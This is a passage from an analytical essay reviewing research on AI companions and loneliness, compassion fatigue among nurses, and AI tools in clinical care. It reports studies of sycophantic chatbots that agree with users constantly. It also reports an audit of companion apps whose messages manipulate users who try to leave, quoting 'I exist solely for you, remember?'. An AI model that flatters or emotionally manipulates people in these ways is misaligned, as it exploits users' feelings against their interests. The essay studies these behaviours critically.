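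The first study confirmed that people mainly look to those close to them for understanding and reassurance. In the second, people who had discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and reassured by it than users of the neutral one did. In the third, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The table shows the differences between the two chatbots in the third and fourth studies, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference of about 0.2 small.

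| What people reported | When | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Effort they expected it would take to be understood by someone close | After one conversation | 0.18 higher |
| Feeling that they had talked about the problem enough | After one conversation | 0.26 higher |
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot | During three weeks | 0.19 lower |
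| Satisfaction with their social interactions | During three weeks | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | During three weeks | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | After three weeks | No clear difference |

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They didn't see other people less or feel less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and those who felt a smaller difference between the two tended to be less satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. This is plausible, but people who were already becoming unhappy with their friends might have started to rate the chatbot more highly by comparison.

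The finding about effort is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from a single conversation with the chatbot and concerns how much effort people expected to need. Nobody checked whether talking to the friend was actually harder.

More importantly for the question about cost, both chatbots were equally patient and asked for nothing in return, so the comparison tests the effect of constant agreement, not constant availability. If availability alone makes friends seem disappointing, it would have affected users of both chatbots, and the comparison would not have detected it. A fourth group in the three-week study used no chatbot, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, so they gave no weekly satisfaction ratings to compare.

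If agreement is the cause, companies can reduce it, as Anthropic did with Claude, without making their chatbots less available. But users may not welcome the change. In the fifth study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

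### Following users for about a year

No trial described so far lasted longer than six weeks. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

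People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, four months later. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. On a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people also tended to use chatbots more later, but people who increased their use did not clearly become more disconnected. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question.

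The first pattern is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. If lonely people seek out chatbots, a survey taken on one day will show that chatbot users are lonelier even if chatbots do them no harm. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause. A man whose father is dying might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier by July because his father is worse. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, such as breakups and moving house, but no survey can cover everything. Folk therefore avoids calling the pattern a "spiral", although he thinks it fits the idea that people talk to AI when they could have had a more rewarding conversation with a person.

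For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more a year later, and heavier users at that point had lower wellbeing. However, this indirect link between early use and later wellbeing was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations or less for each standard deviation of early use. Early use had no clear direct link to later wellbeing.

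At the follow-up, heavier chatbot users spent less time with others in person, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because time with chatbots displaces time with people. But they measured in-person time only at the follow-up, together with wellbeing and current chatbot use. The same pattern could arise if people who had lost touch with their friends filled the time with Character.AI, or if depression made people both stay at home and talk to chatbots.

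Dropout is another problem, because 63% of the original users did not take part in the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and few had refused. But the most intensive users of the app and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. This alone could make heavy use look harmful, because few of the heavy users who were doing well would remain in the sample. The researchers used each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusted the results accordingly. This method is least reliable when people leave for reasons the first survey didn't cover, such as finding a new job or partner during the year.

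### Companions that seem to need their users

Li's suggestion that chatbots offer people no chance to give something back may not apply to companions that appear to have needs of their own. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. The posts describe comfort, a place to explore one's identity and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. They also describe guilt, obligation and grief, even among users who knew the companion was artificial.

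Namvarpour and colleagues explain this by three features that make a companion seem to give and receive. Its replies depend on what the user has just said, its memory gives them a shared past, and it appears to be somebody with a point of view. A company can supply all three without the companion having any feelings. The posts can't show how many teenagers feel this way, because the researchers searched for signs of overreliance and prompted the model that selected quotations to prioritize dependence and distress.

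Companies can profit from this sense of being needed. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such messages made people stay longer. De Freitas argues that they appeal to people's wish to look after others as well as their wish for comfort, so logging off feels like abandoning a friend in need. Such a companion does make demands on its user, although the need it expresses may not exist.

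Human limits bring conversations to an end. When a friend talking with a man at 2 a.m. says she has to be at work at eight, he can stop without feeling that he has rejected her. With a chatbot that never tires, he has to end the conversation himself, and if the companion lasts indefinitely, he also has to end the relationship. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this the absence of natural endpoints. They quote a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it, and had avoided talking to it since. Other users have described guilt and shame about deleting a companion or leaving it idle.

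Knox and colleagues offer their account of the resulting harm as hypotheses for others to test. Making companions mortal might only add to the distress, since children in the 1990s were upset when their digital pets, called Tamagotchis, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, which gave the child a happy ending. A companion could similarly say goodnight at bedtime, which might let the user stop without guilt.

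### Never being a burden, and having nobody else to ask

Chatbot users describe the benefit of not having to impose on anyone, which loneliness scores don't record. The car technician Wan and Hwang interviewed valued this, and *Frictionless Love* (2026) summarises research in which users saw AI companions as non-judgmental and always available. Not being a burden could matter even more to someone with a long illness. A man whose wife has already listened to the same fear many times may value being able to voice it again without watching her grow tired.

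Some people avoid asking for help because they expect a worse reaction than they would get. Cachia and colleagues cite a survey of American college students in which 41% believed others would judge them for seeking help with their mental health, while only 7% said they would judge a fellow student for it. People may also overestimate how much of a burden they are, although the survey did not ask about this. Confiding in a chatbot spares them the fear of being judged, but those who confide only in a chatbot never find out that their friends would have been glad to listen.

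Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI companion, the people around him lose chances to talk to him and to give and receive support. If the man doesn't wake his friend, she sleeps through the night, but she doesn't learn how frightened he is and can't offer to come to the hospital on Friday. Whether he has done her a favour depends on how often he would have called, since many friends would want to hear about one bad night, but a year of them could exhaust her.

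For people with nobody to wake at night, the diary in Li's trial is a better comparison than a friendly fellow student. The chatbot did not reduce loneliness more than the diary did, but it left people in a less negative mood, which is worth having when the alternative is lying awake alone. De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. They can't know what would have happened without it, but even a small share of such reports matters when millions of people use these apps.

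The evidence on very isolated people is limited and mixed. Guingrich and Graziano found that psychologically vulnerable participants did not report larger effects on their social lives than others, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI did not affect people with weaker social networks more strongly. But trials that recruit students or paid survey-takers probably include few people who go for weeks without talking to anyone. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues in which companion users valued emotional validation and the chance to practise social situations, but their social media posts showed increases in several kinds of distress.

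Dunn told UBC that AI companions might be valuable to isolated elderly people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace better food. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, who is more doubtful, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it does not provide the "sense of being known by another person".

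Human company may also be less scarce than it seems, because lonely people can keep each other company. Li's trial paired new students who all had something to gain, and it needed no trained volunteers. A similar scheme might help some of the people who now turn to AI companions. However, a partner would usually be asleep at 2 a.m., and someone who is seriously ill or depressed may not be able to offer support in return.

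## Research on compassion fatigue and the limits of human care

Lonely people can sometimes keep each other company, but someone who is dying or badly hurt usually needs more care than he can give back, and the people who look after him can wear out. This is usually called compassion fatigue. Most research on it concerns nurses, and it helps answer the question about cost because it describes the burdens of caring and where they come from.

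### From Joinson to Figley

Joinson, a nurse, introduced the term "compassion fatigue" in 1992 to describe a change in some emergency department nurses. *Countering Compassion Fatigue* quotes Joinson describing the change as the "loss of the ability to nurture", and mentions growing workloads and long hours among the stresses behind it. Joinson regarded it as a form of burnout unique to caring work.

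Three years later the trauma researcher Charles Figley gave the term a different meaning. According to *Overview and Summary Compassion Fatigue*, Figley defined it as a stress reaction that comes from helping, or wanting to help, someone who has been through a traumatic event. Its symptoms are almost the same as those of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the trauma happened to somebody else. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Compassion Fatigue* (2025) explains that Figley considered the term interchangeable with "secondary traumatic stress" and preferred it for nurses and emergency workers because it sounded less negative.

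*Interventions for Compassion Fatigue in Healthcare Providers* describes how researchers later added aspects of burnout to Figley's definition. "Compassion fatigue" can therefore now mean exhaustion from too much work, symptoms of trauma, or both. Researchers also applied the term outside hospitals. For example, *Compassion fatigue in helping professions* lists a 2011 paper on people looking after relatives with dementia. The table distinguishes compassion fatigue from the ideas that people most often confuse with it.

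| Term | What the carer goes through | What usually brings it on |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Exhaustion, detachment and a feeling that the work achieves little | Prolonged strain in any job, including jobs that involve no caring |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Intrusive memories, avoidance and being constantly on edge | Witnessing or hearing about other people's trauma |
| Empathic distress | Feeling someone's suffering almost as one's own, and wanting to get away | Sharing that person's feelings at the time |
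| Compassion fatigue | Exhaustion and a reduced capacity to care | Repeated contact with suffering, often combined with overwork |

A nurse who treated a child after a road accident may be so upset when the mother starts to cry that she finds a reason to leave the room. This is empathic distress, and it may pass within a minute. If she dreams about the accident for weeks, she has a symptom of secondary traumatic stress. If she is worn out by her shifts and no longer believes that her work helps anyone, she is closer to burnout, which could also develop in a job that doesn't involve caring for people, such as office work.

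### The Professional Quality of Life Scale

Most researchers measure compassion fatigue with the Professional Quality of Life Scale (ProQOL), developed by the psychologist Beth Hudnall Stamm. Carers rate how often they have had each of 30 experiences in the past month, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Ten items measure burnout, ten measure secondary traumatic stress, and ten measure compassion satisfaction, the pleasure people get from doing caring work well. Each set of ten forms a subscale scored from 10 to 50. *Factors influencing compassion satisfaction and compassion fatigue among nurses* classes scores up to 22 as low, 23 to 41 as moderate, and 42 or more as high. The ProQOL gives no single score for compassion fatigue, so researchers have to decide how to combine burnout and secondary traumatic stress.

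Estimates of how many nurses have compassion fatigue differ widely. *Prevalence of secondary traumatic stress in nurses* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that used the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, which covers only symptoms of trauma. *Prevalence and risk factors of compassion fatigue in gynecological and obstetric nurses* (Lv, Che and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that used a different questionnaire, the ProQOL. *The Prevalence and Associated Factors of Compassion Satisfaction and Compassion Fatigue* (Xiong, Wang and Wang, 2025) reports a single survey that also used the ProQOL.

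| Source | Nurses | What counted as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 7,090 in 14 countries | At least 38 points on the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale | 57.3% |
| Lv and colleagues | Obstetric and gynaecological nurses in six studies | Moderate or severe compassion fatigue | 77.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 581 in China | Average or high burnout | 69.0% |
| Xiong and colleagues | The same 581 | High burnout | 1.4% |

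Much of this variation comes from the cut-offs. In the survey by Xiong and colleagues, the share of nurses with burnout falls from over two-thirds to almost none if only high scores count. The cut-off that You and colleagues used is quite low. The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale has 17 items, so a nurse who answered "rarely" to thirteen of them and "occasionally" to the other four would reach 38 points. Lv and colleagues describe a scoring rule with a critical value as low as 17, although the usual ProQOL cut-offs class anything up to 22 as low. They also treat the nurses' average compassion satisfaction score as a sign of severe risk because it exceeds the critical value, although a higher score on that subscale is better.

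Rates also vary by time and place. You and colleagues found a pooled rate of 41.8% in studies published before the COVID-19 pandemic and 63.7% in those published during it. The rate was 67.5% in Asia, 47.4% in Europe and 43.7% in North America. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of compassion fatigue among healthcare professionals* gives a rate of 87% for nurses in Sub-Saharan Africa, but the margin of error runs from 71% to 100%. All 28 studies that You and colleagues pooled used convenience samples, meaning they surveyed whichever nurses were easy to reach. Nurses who were struggling may have been especially keen to answer, or too tired to do so. These figures support the conclusion that many nurses have some symptoms, but not that more than half are seriously unwell.

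### Whether the scores have anything to do with compassion

Critics' more basic objection is that the ProQOL doesn't measure compassion. A nurse could score high on burnout because of her manager, and on secondary traumatic stress because of what she has seen, without becoming less compassionate. If compassion fatigue is a loss of compassion, researchers would need to measure compassion and show that it had fallen.

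The critics also point out that nobody has shown that the most compassionate carers are the most likely to develop compassion fatigue. The ProQOL is unsuitable for testing whether caring burns people out, because agreeing with one of its items, "I am a very caring person", lowers a nurse's burnout score.

Other researchers defend both the concept and the scale. *Compassion fatigue in healthcare providers* (2019) describes compassion fatigue as distinct from burnout and the ProQOL as a reliable tool. But a scale can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In the survey of 323 nurses that reports the cut-offs, burnout and secondary traumatic stress were correlated at 0.62, so nurses with more of one tended to have more of the other. This could reflect a single underlying condition or separate conditions that both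 arise on badly run wards.

The critics' case against the name is convincing. The nurses' distress is real, but calling it compassion fatigue suggests that compassion caused it, and the surveys don't establish that.

### Does caring use up a limited supply?

Many people think a carer can run out of compassion. Gustafsson and Hemberg (2021) interviewed seven nurses for *Compassion fatigue as bruises in the soul*, which describes compassion as an "empathic gift" and compassion fatigue as the result of "compassion overload". Similarly, *The Dual-Path Analysis of the Effect of Difficult Nurse-Patient Relationship* traces compassion fatigue partly to "self-expenditure". On this account, the friend who sits up with the man at 2 a.m. has less to give her own family the next day, and the more she cares about him, the faster she will run out.

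This account predicts that nurses will suffer more over the years, but You and colleagues found lower rates of secondary traumatic stress in studies whose nurses were older and more experienced. Nurses may learn to cope, but those who suffered most may also have left the profession, and a difference between studies doesn't show how individual nurses change.

Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer, who study the neuroscience of emotion, distinguish empathic distress, which makes people want to withdraw, from compassion, in which they feel warmth towards the sufferer and want to help (*The Compassionate Brain*, 2017). They think that sharing distress exhausts carers, while compassion can sustain them. If so, "compassion fatigue" is misnamed, and a carer could care just as much with less exhaustion.

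### Training people in empathy and compassion

To test this, Klimecki, Singer and their colleagues trained volunteers and showed them short silent videos while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Some videos showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and others showed everyday activities. After each video, the volunteers rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings.

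In the first study, *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues taught 28 women a meditation in which they directed wishes such as "May you be happy" towards someone they loved, then themselves, and eventually strangers. The women took a six-hour course and some evening classes, and practised at home. Another 30 women spent a similar amount of time learning to memorise lists by imagining the items along a route through Zurich. Afterwards, the compassion group had more positive feelings while watching videos, including those of people in distress, and the memory group did not. The researchers had expected negative feelings to fall, but the women in the compassion group were as upset as before by what they saw, though they now felt warmth as well.

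The second study, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013), compared compassion with shared distress. For about a week, one group practised feeling other people's suffering as if it were their own, using phrases such as "I share your pain". This increased their negative feelings, even about the everyday videos. They then had about a week of compassion training, after which their negative feelings returned to the original level and their positive feelings rose. Empathy training increased activity in brain regions involved in feeling pain, while compassion training increased activity in regions associated with affiliation and reward.

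*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the study had only 25 women in the training group and 28 in a group that learned memory techniques, and that the researchers did not assign them at random. The amount participants practised was also unrelated to their results, although more practice should have had a larger effect if the training itself was responsible.

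Another problem is that empathy training always came first. The women may have felt better in the second week partly because they had stopped imagining other people's pain every day. The memory group controls for seeing more videos over a fortnight, but not for stopping empathy training. A better comparison would give some people empathy training followed by a week of memory training. If their negative feelings fell just as much, compassion training would explain less of the improvement.

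When participants in the first study watched the videos again, the researchers also encouraged them to use what they had learned. The ratings therefore show what people can do when asked, and some participants may have reported the warmth they thought the researchers wanted.

Longer training has had mixed results. *Differential benefits of mental training types* describes a programme with modules on attention, on understanding others' thoughts, and on emotions such as compassion. The emotional module increased compassion most overall, but only one of the three groups that took it improved clearly more than people who had no training.

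There is better evidence that compassion training doesn't make people less helpful. Klimecki and Singer describe a computer game in which players look for treasure and can use up their keys to open gates for each other. Compassion training made players help more, but memory training did not. So people who feel warmth instead of sharing another person's pain don't seem to lose the wish to help.

These studies make it plausible that people can care about someone who is suffering without suffering themselves, which casts doubt on the idea that caring must exhaust the carer. They do not show that compassion training prevents burnout in nurses. The participants were mostly healthy volunteers who watched clips of up to 18 seconds, with no patients to treat or shifts to finish.

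### Why people avoid empathising

People may also avoid sharing someone's feelings because it is hard mental work, even when it isn't upsetting. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues tested this in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), which reports 11 studies with 1,204 people recruited online. In their "empathy selection task", participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, both of which led to a photograph of a person, such as a child refugee. With one deck, they had to try to feel what the person felt and describe it, while with the other they only had to describe something external, such as the person's age and gender.

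On average, people chose the empathy deck 36% of the time. They avoided it just as much when the people in the photographs were happy, so they weren't simply protecting themselves from distress. Nobody asked them for help, so they weren't avoiding a request for it either. They said empathising took more effort than describing and was more unpleasant, and they thought they were worse at it. When both decks required empathy, they preferred three seconds of it to ten.

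People also chose empathy less often as the task went on. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2% with each choice, or by roughly half over 40 choices. This looks like empathy running out, but people may also have become bored or decided that the effort achieved nothing.

Two of the studies suggest that the limit isn't fixed. Before the task, the researchers gave participants made-up feedback on their practice attempts, telling some that they were better than 95% of people at empathising but only average at describing, and others the opposite. Those told they were good at empathising chose it 48% and 51% of the time in the two studies, so they no longer avoided it. The others chose it 22% and 33% of the time. But the feedback also made participants think they were worse at the alternative, so some may have picked whichever task they thought they were better at.

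Confidence may matter in the same way outside the laboratory. The volunteer on a mental health forum who was afraid of saying the wrong thing found it easier to reply when starting from an AI draft. A friend who doesn't answer the man at 2 a.m. may care about him but not know what to say.

These results only partly fit Klimecki and Singer's account. The task asked people to share feelings, which is the kind of empathy Klimecki and Singer consider exhausting. But Julian Scheffer, Cameron and their colleagues later found that people avoid compassion too. Scheffer says in Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* that people "find it mentally taxing". Compassion may therefore be less distressing than sharing someone's pain but still take effort.

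Cameron expects compassion to feel easier towards family than towards strangers. The photographs showed only strangers whom the participants couldn't help. In one additional study, Cameron and colleagues described events in people's lives instead of only showing faces, and participants chose empathy more often than not. Friends already know what is happening in each other's lives and can help, so the task probably exaggerates how reluctant they are to empathise with each other.

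### What carers gain

Caring also brings satisfaction. In the survey by Xiong and colleagues, 79.2% of nurses had average compassion satisfaction and 15.1% had high satisfaction. None of the 323 nurses in the other survey had low satisfaction. Nurses can feel satisfaction and strain at the same time. *Prevalence and determinants of compassion fatigue among nurses in a district hospital* reports that 44.2% of nurses at a poorly resourced hospital in Bangladesh had high compassion fatigue, yet some nurses there strongly agreed that their work satisfied them.

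Nurses who get more satisfaction from caring tend to be less burnt out. The correlation among the 323 nurses was very strong (−0.77). Satisfaction may protect nurses from burnout, or burnout may make the work less satisfying. The ProQOL also inflates the correlation, because its burnout subscale counts answers such as "I am happy" as signs that a nurse is not burnt out. Satisfaction was much less closely related to secondary traumatic stress (−0.39), so nurses who love their work can still have symptoms such as nightmares.

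### Costs that carers choose and costs that harm them

Suppose two nurses look after the man's father equally well. One sleeps soundly, and the other has nightmares about her patients. If every burden on a carer added to the value of her care, the second nurse's care would be worth more, and treating her nightmares would make it worth less. It is hard to believe that any patient would agree.

Someone who holds the constitutive claim can reply that only the costs a carer chooses to bear add value. This view is more plausible, but it excludes most of what research on compassion fatigue measures. Nobody chooses intrusive memories, and nurses have little say in how many patients they look after. *Compassion fatigue in nurses* connects their exhaustion with overburdened healthcare systems. A study by You and colleagues suggests that staff shortages may explain the higher rates in Asia, though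 it did not test this. Lv and colleagues list little social support, poor sleep and having more children among the factors associated with compassion fatigue in obstetric nurses.

Fatigue of this kind is also poor evidence of care, because a nurse who didn't care about the man's father would be just as tired after a double shift. Even the ten minutes a nurse stays after her shift are weaker evidence of concern if the ward is so short-staffed that nobody can finish on time.

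A sacrifice can harm a carer even if she chooses it. A daughter might give up her job to look after her mother because the only alternative is a bad nursing home. Her sacrifice may show how much she cares, but it would still be better if she could care just as well without being harmed. Feminist critics of self-sacrifice have long made this point.

A carer who suffered no harm would still have limited time. A woman helping a friend in hospital might sleep well, feel no distress and enjoy helping, but she still couldn't be with him on Friday and at her daughter's school play at the same time. Going to the hospital would still mean choosing to be with him. More nurses, better training or AI tools that took over some of the work could spare carers a great deal of suffering without taking that choice away.

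## Studies of caregivers who work alongside AI

AI tools can take over some of a carer's work, but whether anyone gets better care depends on how the saved time is used. A nurse who no longer types up her notes could sit with a patient for ten minutes, or her ward could give her another patient. Trials now provide some evidence about how AI affects carers' time and exhaustion. There is much less evidence about whether working with AI makes people better or worse at caring, and claims about pay are mostly predictions.

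### Suggestions for volunteers

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial of HAILEY, an AI program the researchers built to suggest changes to volunteers' draft replies to people in distress. For example, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The trial recruited 300 people who support others on TalkLife, an online forum. After brief training in empathy, each person answered ten real posts, and a randomly chosen group could ask HAILEY for suggestions.

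Other TalkLife users who compared the replies rated the HAILEY group's more empathic 46.9% of the time and the other group's 37.4% of the time. On an automated empathy scale from 0 to 6, the HAILEY group averaged 1.77 and the other group 1.48, a gain of 19.6%. The gain was 38.9% among volunteers who said they found replies hard to write, and 11.9% among the rest. But volunteers answered that question after they had finished writing, so some who would have struggled without good suggestions may have reported no difficulty.

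Only 2.6% of volunteers consulted HAILEY for every post and always used its suggestions, while 22.4% never consulted it. Like PeerPen, it seems most useful to people who want to help but don't know what to say. However, Sharma and colleagues left out posts about suicide and self-harm, and the people who had written the posts never saw the replies. Nearly 70% of participants felt more confident about giving support afterwards, but the researchers did not test how well participants wrote after they stopped using HAILEY.

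### Drafted replies, automatic notes and patient histories

Hospitals have tried AI for several tasks that take up clinicians' time. It can draft replies to patients' online messages. An "ambient scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. A chatbot can ask patients about their symptoms before they see a doctor.

For *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) followed 122 doctors in San Diego. Fifty-two of them had volunteered to receive AI-drafted replies and were randomly assigned to get them immediately or three weeks later. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians had access to drafts.

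Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two note-taking AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to continue their usual practice for two months. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger, non-randomized study that compared over 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients and relatives at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a report.

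The table keeps the effects on time, strain and patients' experience apart. A dash means that the source gives no result.

| Source | Task | Time | Clinicians' strain | Patients' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Drafting replies | Reading took 21.8% longer; no clear change in replying | – | – |
| Garcia and colleagues, in Hu and colleagues | Drafting replies | No change | Task load and exhaustion fell | – |
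| Lukac and colleagues | Taking notes | 9.5% less time on notes with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | Exhaustion lower by 0.32 points (DAX) and 0.23 (Nabla) on a scale from 0 to 4 | – |
| Mass General Brigham | Taking notes | 16 minutes less on notes a day | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues | Taking histories | Consultations 28.7% shorter | 54.1% of doctors thought it reduced their workload | Patients gave doctors 3.87 out of 5 for attentiveness, against 3.36 without the chatbot |

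AI-drafted replies save little time because clinicians have to read them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Even so, the study found that messages were handled 6.76% faster. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. Using it made writing faster, but reading the drafts took up the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that errors in drafts could also slow doctors down, though the researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

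### Less exhaustion without much more time

Clinicians in some of these studies felt less exhausted even though they saved little or no time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study that Mass General Brigham describes, thinks the time savings are too small to explain the fall in burnout that others have found. Doctors may be relieved that they no longer have to remember every detail until they can write it down. They also knew they had a new tool and may have expected to feel better.

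The largest improvements come from studies without a comparison group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined this result with two others and found that the odds of burnout had roughly halved. But most of the evidence on scribes comes from volunteers using one of two commercial products, and Gong and colleagues rate their certainty as low. By their estimate, the odds in a new hospital could fall by 94% or almost quadruple. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that those who used AI for paperwork thought it saved them 26 minutes a day but were not clearly less burdened or exhausted than those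 who didn't.

These measures mostly concern exhaustion from work, so they don't show whether clinicians recovered the capacity to care that compassion fatigue is supposed to reduce. Most of the trials also studied doctors, who provide less of the daily care than nurses and care assistants.

One trial that did study nurses used AI to care for them. Gong and colleagues describe how Baek and Cha divided 120 nurses among an app that chose exercises to reduce each nurse's burnout, a standard programme and a waiting list. Over four weeks, the app group's average score for exhaustion from working with patients fell from 62.6 to 42.0. The effect is large, but it comes from a single short trial.

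### What patients notice

In the chatbot trial in China, the average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, yet patients who had talked to the chatbot first found their doctors more attentive, more respectful and easier to talk to. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Their doctors had also read about their symptoms beforehand, and perhaps used the shorter time better. The review *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* describes a similar trial by Wan and colleagues with 2,164 outpatients. When nurses worked with an AI, patients had to repeat questions less often (3.2% against 14.4%) and fewer showed negative emotions (2.4% against 7.8%).

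These results count against the idea that patients value a carer's attention according to how much of her time it takes. A doctor who asks what the last three doctors asked spends several minutes without making the patient feel cared for. However, these were brief visits between strangers, and a man whose father is dying may care a great deal about whether the doctor stays.

Evidence on AI scribes is weaker. In a network of emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the doctor used a scribe, compared with 76.6% otherwise. Patients whose doctor used a scribe were no more likely to recommend the department. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* found that 70.1% of 2,202 patients at Stanford called the scribe helpful, but it had no comparison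 group. The ISRCTN registration of a newer study, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, calls the lack of research on patients a "critical evidence gap".

Patients may like AI-drafted messages as long as they don't think about who wrote them. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Cavalier and colleagues in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory group preferred AI drafts that doctors had lightly edited to replies that doctors had written. They were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had been involved, which is an example of the AI penalty.

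### More patients or more time for each

Caregivers use some of the time AI saves to see more patients. Doctors who took part in the Chinese trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15.3% more than similar colleagues who didn't take part. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, so the faster ones may have been more willing to join. In the American hospitals, scribe users saw half a patient more per week and brought in an extra $167 a month. Seeing more patients helps people on a waiting list by making human care less scarce, but it doesn't give them longer conversations.

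Half a visit a week probably doesn't account for all the time saved. Scribe users spent 13 fewer minutes a day on the records system, or about an hour over a five-day week. Mass General Brigham does not say where the rest of the time went, only that clinicians spent as much time on records outside working hours as before. So there is little evidence yet that doctors will use the time to sit with patients, or that hospitals will fill all of it with appointments.

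### Robots that made work in a Japanese care home

Time logs can miss new tasks that a machine creates. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a care home that tried three robots. Staff soon gave up on Hug, a machine for lifting residents, because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Paro, a robot seal, needed supervision. One resident became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and another tried to pull off its fur. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

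Wright concluded that staff had less time to talk with and comfort residents because they had to look after the robots. He studied one home, and the robots were much less capable than current AI. But software can create similar work. The 17 family doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* began to word what they said for both the patient and the scribe, and spent a fair amount of time correcting its notes. A doctor might now describe a rash aloud for the scribe to record. Some patients may like hearing what she sees, while others may feel that she is dictating.

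### Family carers who confide in AI

Relatives who act as carers have no set shifts and no scribe. Many use AI for information and comfort while still providing the care themselves. Spruill's *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (2026) describes Heather Ruby, whose husband learned that he had cancer. Ruby didn't want counselling or a support group, so she asked ChatGPT, which she named Lloyd, how to look after him and whether it was healthy to feel angry. She says it "saved my life so I could get through all of the emotions" at night. Ruby has since built an AI app for carers, so she now has a business interest in this use of AI.

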